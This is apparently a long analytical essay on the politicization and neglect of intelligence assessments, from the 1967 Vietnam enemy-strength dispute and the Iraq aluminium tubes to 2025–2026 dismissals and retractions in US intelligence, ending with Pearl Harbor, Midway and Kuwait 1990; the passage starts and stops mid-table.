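| July 1966 | National estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams, CIA analyst | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | Military command | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, in answer to the State Department | about 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Compromise reached in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadre; militia uncounted |
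| November 1967 | Special national estimate | 208,000 at most; militia uncounted |

Part of the dispute was honest, since village militia were hard to count and the command argued that they had little military value. The CIA's own head of analysis later called the evidence for the higher number "spongy". But some of the officers defending the command's total did not believe it. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, told the CIA's George Allen in July 1967 that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000 because that was the command's position. According to Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued the command's case most fiercely, admitted years later that he hadn't believed it either.

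Helms wanted a single agreed figure, so in September he sent George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon to get one. Carver cabled that the command was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had in effect imposed a ceiling of 300,000. Westmoreland's intelligence chief told Carver to take the command's figures or leave them. Robert Komer, a close aide of Johnson's who now ran the pacification programme, lectured Carver for an hour on how hard it was to convince the press that progress was being made. Komer opposed putting any number on the irregulars because the total would then pass 400,000, which he called politically unacceptable. According to Allen, Komer told Carver over dinner that the true figure was beside the point.

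After three days of argument, Carver gave in, and the parties agreed to leave the militia out of the count. Several participants said Helms had ordered this by cable. But Carver said he had proposed the deal himself, and Helms said in 1992 that he could not recall sending such an order. Helms added that Carver already knew his view that the agencies had to settle on some figure and that it hardly mattered which.

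The special estimate of 13 November 1967 was lower still. Its conclusions put the enemy at 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. A careful reader could learn further in that the categories had changed since the previous year and that the enemy's total strength was "considerably greater", but few senior readers were likely to get that far. Eight days later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was certainly losing.

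In December 1967 the CIA's Saigon station reported signs of a coming nationwide offensive. Carver forwarded the report to the White House with a note that it should not be read as the agency's considered view. The offensive began at the end of January, during the Tet holiday, and stunned the American public.

The accuracy of the higher count is still disputed. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet offensive showed that the agreed figures were about right. The political scientist James Wirtz treats the dispute largely as one about whom to count as a combatant. Moïse, a historian who wrote a book on Tet, rejects that account and finds the evidence of deliberate distortion convincing. The case for politicization rests on what the command's own officers believed and the reasons its leaders gave, so it can be made without settling the number. Ellsworth Bunker, the US ambassador,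 warned the White House in October that a leak of the higher figures would be "devastating".

Moïse also thinks Johnson seems to have known what the official figures left out. If so, the command's figures misled the press, Congress and the public more than they misled the president, as Rovner's model would predict. The model fits less well on the source of the pressure. Rovner describes pressure from the White House, but in Ford's account most of it came from Saigon, from a general whose staff was measuring his success. Closeness seems to have mattered here after all. The command's intelligence officers took orders from Westmoreland and could not change their position. The CIA's station in Saigon had for some time tended to defend the command's ceiling, out of concern about political embarrassment. CIA analysts in Washington resisted most strongly, until their director decided other disputes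 mattered more.

### Giving ground to keep access

Helms's decision is an example of soft politicization. In 1967 he was resisting the military and the White House over whether bombing North Vietnam was working. The CIA thought it was not seriously limiting the enemy's operations in the South. His biographer Thomas Powers concluded that Helms simply didn't want to fight about the enemy count as well.

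It is easy to sympathise. A chief who fights over everything may soon have nobody to brief, and Betts has asked whether it is really wrong to soften the presentation of bad news if bluntness would only get it thrown out. Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, replies that there is little evidence the bargain works. (An outside evaluator that depends on an AI company for access to its models may face the same temptation.)

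His main example is the Soviet missile of 1969. The Nixon administration wanted the Senate to approve a missile-defence system and needed the missile to look more dangerous than many analysts thought it was. Senators noticed the gap, and Warner recounts that William Fulbright complained in a hearing that what Helms had told him in private "sure didn't sound like" what the defense secretary was saying. Helms made sure the published estimates matched the administration's position, and he appeared before Congress beside the defense secretary. He later explained that he would have lost the argument anyway and that fighting it would have permanently damaged the agency. The White House kept excluding the agency from high-level discussions. Nixon fired Helms in 1972, and the board that had produced the national estimates was gone by the following year.

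The other example is George Tenet, the CIA's director before the Iraq war. After the attacks of September 2001, he worked hard to regain the White House's confidence. In 2002 he declassified intelligence that supported the president's case against Iraq, though he knew of his analysts' doubts. When no weapons turned up, officials blamed the CIA, and Tenet resigned in 2004.

Two cases are a small sample, and both directors served presidents who might have shut them out whatever they did. Nixon had blamed the CIA for his election defeat in 1960, so perhaps nothing could have won him over. The 1967 case is also less clear than the other two. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, kept asking for the CIA's reports on the bombing and valued them highly. But he had sought the agency's judgments before Helms gave way on the count, so the concession may not have gained the agency anything. Still,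 Rovner's examples show that conceding does not guarantee access, and it leaves the published estimate wrong or misleading.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Its analysts judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Within weeks specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, pointed out that the tubes matched ones Iraq had used for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau later sided with the Energy Department. The disagreement was over a year old when the Bush administration began to make its public case for war.

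On 1 August 2002 the CIA sent senior officials a paper that confidently linked Iraq's aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme. The FPRI essay describes this view as apparently a minority position among the intelligence agencies, but the October national estimate attributed it to most of them. The difference may depend on whether one counts agencies or centrifuge specialists, many of whom worked for the Energy Department.

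Officials began making public claims about the tubes before the estimate was finished. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on television that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". President Bush cited them at the United Nations four days later. The classified estimate, which Congress received on 1 October, recorded the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Energy Department agreed, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

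Three days later the CIA published a white paper based on the estimate. It dropped qualifying phrases such as "we judge" and reduced the dispute over the tubes to a remark that some specialists thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that those specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but argued for the nuclear explanation, with Tenet sitting behind him. In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and American inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no revived centrifuge programme.

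CIA analysts had concluded by the spring of 2001 that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, so White House pressure in 2002 cannot explain why they first took that view. That pressure may help explain why the agency kept to it. The clearest distortion came at the end, when officials presented the disputed judgment to the public as close to fact.

### What the inquiries could and couldn't find

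The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressuring analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, found that analysts had not made or changed any judgment in response to political pressure. It accepted that they had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt, but blamed their errors on poor analysis and a widely shared assumption that Saddam Hussein still had the weapons.

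Both inquiries had limits. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2004, and Tomes recounts that Democrats on the committee thought the report had avoided the question of how the administration skewed intelligence. The two parties agreed to postpone that question. When the committee published its second report in 2008, its chairman, John Rockefeller, said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". The Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

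The finding has a deeper problem if Pillar is right that most politicization needs no order and that analysts may not recognise it in their own work. Investigators who ask analysts whether anyone told them to change a judgment will then mostly get an honest no. The reviewers in the invented example above and their analysts would easily pass such an inquiry. Rovner thinks this indirect politicization occurred in 2002. The FPRI essay quotes Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, as saying that constant requests from the Pentagon and the White House to keep looking led analysts to concentrate on what their "political masters" wanted to hear.

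This reply can be taken too far. If pressure leaves no trace even in the analyst's memory, no inquiry could clear anyone. Pillar concedes that very few cases can be proved, because nobody knows what an agency would have written under a different government. Warner warns that politicians also use the charge of politicization to win arguments. A rival explanation for Iraq is that analysts were guessing from Saddam's past behaviour because inspectors had left in 1998, and Pillar himself says that belief in the weapons was widely shared.

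Rovner's dissertation gives a way to test such charges without relying on confessions. The best evidence is a paper trail showing pressure. Without one, an investigator should look for complaints that several people corroborate, sudden departures from normal methods, and products that hide doubt or disagreement. Rovner infers politicization only if all three are present. Vietnam has the paper trail. For Iraq, there were repeated complaints, and the methods changed. The October estimate raised Iraq's possible stock of chemical agent from no more than 100 tons to as much as 500, and the higher figure was based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. The public white paper plainly hid doubt, but the classified estimate did so less consistently, since it recorded the dissents about the tubes. By these tests, the charge is strong for the white paper and weaker,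 though still serious, for the classified estimate.

Pillar traces the problem to analysts working for the people whose policies they assess. This implies loosening that connection, which would make the analysts' work somewhat less relevant. Rovner would instead keep secret intelligence out of public debate, so that leaders have less to gain by distorting it. That would be hard to reconcile with the safeguard Gates relied on, a wide readership in Congress, but those readers are also among the people a leader most wants an estimate to persuade.

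## What happens when analysts are punished for their conclusions?

In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) adds retaliation to the forms of pressure in Rovner's typology because firing an analyst may change the next report, even though it cannot change one already issued. Retaliation targets the workforce instead of a single estimate. In 2002 and 2003, officials tried to get rid of two experts whose assessments they disliked, but the Trump administration has removed people and revoked security clearances much more openly since January 2025. It says it is ending bias by doing so. Curlee served on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump and is now a severe critic of the administration.

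### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In January 2025 Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, to invade the United States. Curlee passed the question to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who combine the views of the 18 US intelligence agencies. The wording nearly matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. A president should want to know whether the facts support a legal claim, but only a "yes" would have been convenient for the administration.

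On 26 February the council answered that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. The FBI partly dissented, relying on interviews with detained migrants, but most of the other agencies thought the migrants had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear. Trump invoked the act anyway on 15 March, proclaiming that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime".

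Five days later the New York Times disclosed the assessment. Its reporters Savage, Barnes and Haberman later used internal emails to describe what followed. On 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, sent the article to Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and said it was necessary to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new version by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". He partly conceded the point at issue, arguing that sending migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela wasn't directing the gang. On 3 April he asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president, and for more about Biden's border policy. "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not," he wrote. Collins accepted some of the edits.

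The second memo, dated 7 April, kept the main judgment that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA" and was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed, but still thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Kent was reportedly happy with the memo and ordered it declassified, and Gabbard's office released it on 5 May in response to a freedom-of-information request. On 13 May, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

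The emails make it hard to believe that Kent's request was innocent. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, sets out an innocent explanation alongside the political one. Policymakers often ask analysts to look again, and new interviews with migrants might have come in since February. But the passages that reporters quoted contain complaints about a news story and political damage, and no mention of new interviews. The FBI's dissent in the second memo cited reporting "as of February 2024", a year before the first memo. Kent had some support inside the government for describing Venezuela's ties to the gang more fully. The FBI had argued in a January 2025 memo, described in the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*, that the regime was enabling the gang's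 expansion. Gabbard's office called the Times story "false and fabricated".

On this evidence, Kent's pressure affected what the memo emphasized but not its conclusion. The pressure also came after the president had publicly committed himself, as Rovner's model predicts.

The administration has given several reasons for the dismissals. Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*). *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reported that, according to officials, whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda. A year later, an unnamed intelligence official told Reuters that the pair had created a toxic workplace and had a history of politicizing intelligence,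 but also gave no evidence. These reasons could all be true, and new administrations often replace senior officials. But the dismissals came eight days after the release of a memo that had damaged the president's legal case, and nothing published explains them better than that memo does.

### Clearances, a director and nineteen papers

Many jobs outside government also require a security clearance (permission to see secrets), so revoking one can punish people who no longer work for the state. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former intelligence officers who, in Curlee's words, "had spoken on Russian election interference". In August 2025 Gabbard revoked those of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing and leaking intelligence. *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, notes that she offered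 no proof and that her announcement exposed a CIA officer working under cover abroad.

After American forces attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged in a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that they had done less damage than Trump claimed. Betts writes that the administration repudiated the assessment after the press reported it. The administration later fired the agency's director, and Curlee gives the agency's damage assessments as the reason. The order of events supports that, but the motive is less certain because officials might have blamed the director for the leak instead of the judgment. Whatever the motive, analysts elsewhere may well have concluded that they could be punished for unwelcome judgments.

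On 20 February 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products that he said fell short of professional standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". He acted after a review by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House body chaired by Devin Nunes, a former congressman and longtime Trump ally. The CIA published redacted versions of three of the products. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examines one of the three, a 2021 paper on how women were recruiting for violent white-supremacist groups. He finds that its analysis was sound and its forecast proved correct. In 2025 an American court sentenced Dallas Humber, who made propaganda for a violent white-supremacist network, to 30 years in prison.

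Stabile's check addresses only part of the charge. An accurate paper may still have been written because an earlier administration favored the topic. Former officials who read the three papers said the papers reflected the priorities of past governments. Stabile replies that the first Trump administration had named two of the same groups in its own counterterrorism strategy. A questionable choice of topic is a reason to commission different papers, not to withdraw accurate ones, though outsiders cannot judge the other 16 papers.

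### A split at the top, and raw reports in public

After the dismissals, Gabbard moved the National Intelligence Council and the staff who prepare the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence, from the CIA to her office. She said this would end politicization. The move also gave her, a political appointee, more direct control over both groups.

In response, the CIA stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments, Reuters reported in June 2026, including ones on Iran, where the United States had been at war since February. Reuters's sources, all anonymous, attributed the dispute mainly to a task force Gabbard had set up to root out politicization. The CIA accused the task force of bypassing the rules on sharing and declassifying secrets, while officials on Gabbard's side said the CIA had blocked the group's access to intelligence. Her spokeswoman denied any breakdown and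 said the two organisations worked together daily.

Gabbard's loyalty does not seem to have won her much influence. When her assessment of Iran's nuclear plans contradicted Trump, he said, "I don't care what she said." ICIJ's *Intelligence official Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, a Gabbard ally, leaves two jobs*, published with the Washington Post, reported that Gabbard's office was not central to the decisions to strike Iran or to seize Venezuela's president, and that Ratcliffe's team appeared to have the most influence. Kent resigned in March 2026 over the Iran war. When Gabbard announced she would leave at the end of June, Trump named Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that Pulte removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days.

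On 16 July 2026, Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". To support Trump's claim, the White House released a large set of documents that included raw reporting, which is field reports that analysts have not yet checked against other evidence. Such reports normally carry notes on how reliable the source is.

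Curlee's main example from the release is a three-page CIA note asserting that China's Communist Party decided in mid-2018 to defeat Trump. The note has no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. It could still be right, and the agencies' joint conclusion could be wrong, but a reader can't tell. Leaders who publish notes like this no longer need analysts to agree with them, so they don't need to pressure them.

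### The administration's case

The administration says it is correcting bias that predates it. Its main example is the assessment, finished in the last days of the Obama administration, that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Ratcliffe's review found real faults in that assessment. The analysts were rushed, and access to the evidence was too restricted. The assessment also included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior analysts. In July 2025 Gabbard released a 46-page critique that the House intelligence committee had written in 2020. Anyone who thinks the CIA should have recorded its doubts about Iraq more fully should take these complaints seriously.

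The problems found by the review do not support the administration's conclusion. Curlee accepts that there were problems, but points out that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had upheld the assessment, with the support of Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state. A hurried process and a bad source are grounds for revising a paper, but Gabbard went much further and accused Obama of ordering a story that he knew was untrue. The Justice Department then tried to have a grand jury investigate former intelligence chiefs.

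Betts thinks those charges will almost certainly fail and that the administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by intelligence staff. He also worries about the exchange of accusations itself. Republicans describe the agencies as part of a Democratic "deep state", and Democrats reply that Republicans have corrupted them. Each party gives its supporters reasons to distrust whatever the agencies produce when the other is in power. Betts expects whichever party is out of power to see the agencies' claim to objectivity as hollow. A future president who replaced the current leaders with neutral professionals might then appear to be taking revenge.

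### Why the rules did not bind leaders

Congress had tried to protect analysts after the intelligence failures over September 2001 and Iraq. A 2004 law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), required the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and free of political considerations. The director's office set detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and has since revised. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), forbids shaping an assessment to suit an audience, agenda or policy. Analysts must separate evidence from judgment, consider alternatives, bring significant disagreements to readers' attention and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must also use fixed terms for probability, in which "probably", the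 word used in the Venezuela memo, means 55 to 80 per cent.

The memo followed these rules closely. It included the FBI's dissent, explained in half a page how analysts had weighed the law-enforcement sources, and listed signs that would change their minds, such as weapons transfers to the gang. The rules may well have helped the judgment survive Kent's edits. They didn't protect Collins, because the directive doesn't limit whom a director may dismiss. The directive makes agency heads responsible for applying the standards but sets no penalty if they don't, and the director can rewrite it.

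An analyst who suspects politicization can go to the analytic ombudsman, who may advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry. Analysts outside the director's office must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential. The directive requires the ombudsman to operate independently, but the ombudsman reports to a deputy of the director and cannot reverse a decision. Congress placed the post within the director's office in the 2004 law. This arrangement works tolerably for a complaint about a heavy-handed manager, but not for one about the director. Zulauf, who held the post from 2018 to 2021, wrote in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021) that objectivity depends on formal processes and sometimes on "personal courage". People who lose their clearances can appeal to a panel, but according to Curlee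 the agency's head can ignore its findings.

That left Congress, where the Senate intelligence committee received copies of Kent's emails on 21 May 2025, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). In July the Senate confirmed Kent on a party-line vote to run the National Counterterrorism Center, where he would oversee terrorism assessments. Gates had relied on readers in both parties to expose slanted work. In this case both parties had the emails, but the president's party held the majority. In December 2025 Congress provided for an annual survey of staff on analytic objectivity, but it also repealed the director's duty to brief the intelligence committees each year on reviews of finished analysis.

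Curlee wants Congress to write the standards into law, require notice before a director removes the council's chair, and give the ombudsman a direct line to the oversight committees. These steps would make retaliation slower and more visible, but they would still depend on Congress being willing to act on what it learned.

### Has fear changed the assessments?

The dismissals, revocations and retractions are public facts, even where the motives are disputed. It is much harder to show that analysts now write differently because of them.

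The best evidence so far comes from surveys. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shane Harris's report in The Atlantic that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return. The agency's ombudsman runs the voluntary survey. Harris got the results from people familiar with them, and it isn't clear how many employees answered. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, says that a survey required by law showed staff beginning to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. In The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters report of November 2026, he adds that there is "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics, but he has not published that evidence. Surveys like these measure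 how staff feel, so they don't show whether pressure changed what analysts wrote.

The Defense Intelligence Agency still produced its assessment of the damage in Iran the month after Gabbard fired the council's leaders, so any deterrent effect of those firings was incomplete in June 2025. It may have grown after the agency's own director was fired.

Curlee links analysts' fear to the Iran war of 2026, in which the White House seemed surprised that Tehran would close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and that the regime could outlive its supreme leader. She writes that the administration had shut out, punished or ignored analysis, and also that no one was willing to forecast such crises. If analysts warned the president and he ignored them, their analysis was sound and the problem was receptivity, whereas if they kept quiet, the problem was soft politicization. Even if no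 one was afraid, the assessments could have been weakened by the CIA's absence from the council's work on Iran, or by the loss of staff when Gabbard cut her office by about 40 per cent. No public prewar assessment shows which of these happened.

Some self-censorship is normal, so the claim about fear needs evidence that self-censorship has increased. Curlee describes briefing a general in Baghdad in March 2005 who sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the result for his call with the president. She printed it, although nobody had threatened her. The new standards and ombudsman were only just being introduced at the time.

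Two of Rovner's three signs of hidden pressure seem to be present. Complaints have come from several sources, and the CIA's withdrawal from joint assessments and the undated China note both suggest that normal methods have changed. But nobody has yet shown that analysts hid doubt or disagreement in a finished assessment written since the dismissals.

That may change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Himes, who will chair the House committee from January, plans to investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts have censored themselves. If the committee can obtain drafts, it can compare what analysts first wrote with what their agencies published, but it will have more difficulty detecting papers that analysts were too afraid to start.

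## Why do decision-makers ignore sound warnings?

A leader who dislikes an assessment can leave it unread, or read it and carry on as before, which is easier than changing it or firing the person who wrote it. Nobody investigates this unless a disaster follows, so there is less evidence of irrelevance than of politicization. Betts and the Brown Commission nevertheless thought irrelevance was the more likely failure.

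### What leaders want from analysts

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* (2006) that policymakers do not want the best intelligence, though they always claim to, because good intelligence often raises doubts about what they are doing. He later argued, according to Mohr's summary in War on the Rocks, that analysts and policymakers are bound to clash because they have different needs and perspectives.

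The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of a 2010 article by Jervis, explains those needs. Presidents have to sell their policies, and they want intelligence to support them because the public trusts it. They also need to feel at ease with their decisions. That is easier if one option looks better than the others in every respect, although Jervis notes that there is no guarantee such an option exists. A leader who has decided that a war is necessary will tend to believe that it will also be cheap. An analyst who questions only the cost then seems to be attacking the whole policy.

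This explains why even good news can be unwelcome. When the CIA rejected the domino theory in 1964, it described a safer world than President Johnson feared, but it also removed his main reason for fighting.

Jervis argues that leaders have a reason beyond vanity to be confident. Subordinates who sense that the president has doubts may carry out a policy half-heartedly and so cause it to fail. A leader who has made a decision therefore has a defensible reason to stop listening to warnings. If this is right, a warning is most likely to be heeded before the decision, when analysts can often say least about what will happen.

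Steinberg (2014), in *The Policymaker’s Perspective*, is kinder to policymakers. James Steinberg had worked on both sides, in the State Department's intelligence bureau and later as deputy national security adviser to President Clinton and deputy secretary of state under President Obama. In his experience most policymakers don't resist bad news if it is reliable and timely, because they know that pretending won't help. What they resent is uncertainty. They are let down when analysts say "I don't know", and equally annoyed when analysts are confident and wrong. (Henry Kissinger was more forgiving after the 1974 coup in Portugal took Washington by surprise: "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?")

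Steinberg adds that policymakers often see analysts as naysayers who list every obstacle and never an opportunity. They also think analysts are cut off from the world they write about. A senior official has met the foreign leader in question and visited the country. The analyst may have done neither, yet may refuse to consider the official's impressions for fear of tainting the analysis.

The words "reliable and timely" make Steinberg's claim hard to refute, because an official can nearly always find some reason to call an unwelcome warning unreliable. But Steinberg and Jervis may have different kinds of bad news in mind. News of an obstacle, such as a downed bridge, helps an official carry out a plan, while news that the plan is unnecessary helps only an official who is still willing to change it.

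He recommends more contact between analysts and policymakers. Analysts should explain how they reached a judgment and what future events would show it to be wrong. Policymakers should tell analysts what they have learned from their own meetings and keep intelligence officers in the room during policy debates. He accepts that an arm's-length relationship protects against politicization, but "at a high cost of irrelevance". To limit the risk of politicization, he relies on a nonpartisan director of national intelligence, inspectors general and strict congressional oversight, safeguards that looked stronger in 2014 than they do now.

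### Decisions that don't wait for intelligence

Stephen Marrin, the former CIA analyst who questioned whether closeness distorts analysis, has an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. Policymakers have to assess a foreign situation to decide what to do about it, and analysts then assess it again. If the two agree, the analysts' paper is redundant, and if they disagree, policymakers prefer their own view. On this account, strategic analysis has little influence because it repeats a step that somebody with more power has already taken, and neither better writing nor an office closer to policymakers would change that.

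Some officials describe their work this way. Paul Wolfowitz, who ran policy at the Pentagon under the first President Bush, thought policymakers must become "in effect, the senior analyst on their core accounts", according to Davis in *Paul Wolfowitz on Intel*. Another essay in War on the Rocks points out that, to senior readers, an assessment is the anonymous judgment of junior people, produced by a process they can't see, and that it competes with relationships they have built over decades. The essay recommends that analysts help such readers find and organise data, which they value more than judgments.

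Pillar makes a similar argument about Iraq. He is struck by how small a part the prewar intelligence played in the decision to invade. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, notes that neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice read the whole October 2002 estimate at the time, when the public campaign for war was already under way.

Officials cared so much about a document that hardly affected their decision because they still had to persuade the audience in Rovner's model, and the assessment could help them do that.

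A good deal of evidence supports the argument that intelligence has little influence. In October 1990 a national intelligence estimate correctly forecast the break-up of Yugoslavia, but it made almost no difference to American policy. One exception came in 1979, when President Carter suspended his plan to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea after new estimates showed that the North's army was much larger than previously thought. But Congress already disliked the plan, so the estimates may have mattered mostly because they gave his opponents a stronger case.

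Marrin's reasoning is also hard to test. An estimate that agrees with a leader counts as redundant, although it may have reassured the leader, and an official's "own" view may come partly from years of reading analysts' papers. Still, the reasoning usefully implies that intelligence should have the most influence when decision-makers cannot judge the question independently, which is often the case with an enemy's battle plans but seldom with a foreign president's character.

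### Pearl Harbor and Midway

In December 1941 Japan surprised the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Six months later the same fleet, warned in advance, was waiting for the Japanese navy near Midway, an atoll northwest of Hawaii. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, compares the two in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* to find out why some warnings work. He disagrees with most earlier writers. "We have misunderstood why intelligence fails for the past 50 years," he told Issvoran (2013), in *Dahl Analyzes Intelligence Failures, Successes*.

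Dahl thinks stopping an attack requires precise, tactical intelligence about it and decision-makers who are willing to listen. The usual view instead blames failure on a lack of imagination. According to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, Congress's inquiry concluded that with more imagination somebody should have seen the base as a likely target.

Before Pearl Harbor, the commanders in Hawaii had plenty of general warning. On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, to treat its message as a "war warning". But the likely targets it listed were in Southeast Asia and the Philippines. No one gave Kimmel a date or told him that Hawaii was the target, and his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, had lost track of some of Japan's aircraft carriers. A later inquiry found that Washington should have sent more information.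 It also found, according to Air Force Magazine (2016), that Kimmel and his army counterpart, Walter Short, had failed to carry out their responsibilities given the warnings they did receive.

By May 1942, a team of codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of the main Japanese naval code and knew that a large operation was coming against a place the Japanese called "AF". Rochefort believed this was Midway. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how the fleet's new commander, Chester Nimitz, let him set a trap to check. The garrison on Midway announced by uncoded radio that its desalination plant had broken down, and soon afterwards the codebreakers read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. On 27 May, Layton told Nimitz that air strikes would probably come on the morning of 4 June, and forecast the direction and distance from which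 the Japanese would approach. He was almost exactly right. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), which the navy codebreaker Laurance Safford wrote in 1944, gives Rochefort the largest share of the credit.

Nimitz was willing to listen, and he had better reasons to do so than Kimmel had. Whether decision-makers listen to a warning depends partly on whether they believe the danger is serious and partly on whether they trust the people reporting it. Pearl Harbor had convinced every American officer in the Pacific that the danger was serious. Intelligence officers had then earned some trust in early May, when their work led to the Battle of the Coral Sea, in which the Americans turned back a Japanese advance towards Australia.

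The comparison can't show whether precision or receptivity mattered more, because both were low in 1941 and both were high in 1942. In describing the book's main finding, its publisher puts precise intelligence first, whereas a review from Air University says that information was available and presented in both cases and that the major difference lay with the decision-makers. The two conditions also affect each other. Dahl told START, a research consortium on terrorism, that a decision-maker won't accept even great analysis without "some darn solid evidence". His example is a warning to American aviation officials before September 2001 that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs. On his account, low receptivity is often a reasonable response to thin evidence.

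Dahl tests his argument on nine further cases, including Kuwait in 1990, but a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly found the treatment cursory and too confined to the American point of view. The argument is also discouraging for those who give strategic warning, because if leaders act mainly on precise evidence of a particular attack, they will usually act late.

Distance explains little of the difference between the two battles, since Layton was the fleet's intelligence officer throughout and had as direct a route to Kimmel as to Nimitz. But closeness did help at Midway, where Rochefort could test a plausible guess, and come close to proving it, only because his commander was near enough and interested enough to approve an experiment. Rochefort had quarrelled with navy headquarters, further away in Washington, and it removed him from his post before the end of the year despite his success.

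### Kuwait, July 1990

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the intelligence was fairly specific but senior officials still weren't persuaded, a combination missing from Dahl's two cases. The crisis arose quickly. A CIA officer who spent a week in Baghdad that June recalled at a Brookings event (2015) that nobody there had mentioned Kuwait, except as a place on the way to the Persian Gulf. On 17 July Saddam Hussein publicly threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates over their oil production. Al-Monitor (2015) reports that more than 100,000 Iraqi troops had mobilised by 25 July.

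On that day Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, issued a memorandum headed "warning of war". According to a scholar quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, Allen wrote that Iraq was close to being able to launch an operation large enough to occupy much of Kuwait, and he put the chance of some military operation at better than 60 per cent. Pat Lang, the senior officer for the Middle East at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), was sending similar warnings up his own chain of command, while their colleagues were publishing calmer assessments. The table draws on the DIA's chronology of the war, which FAS, a group of American scientists, has put online.

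| Date, 1990 | Warnings from individual officers | The DIA's published assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Lang: the Iraqi activity is "not a rehearsal" | Iraq is "unlikely to use significant force"; small incursions are possible |
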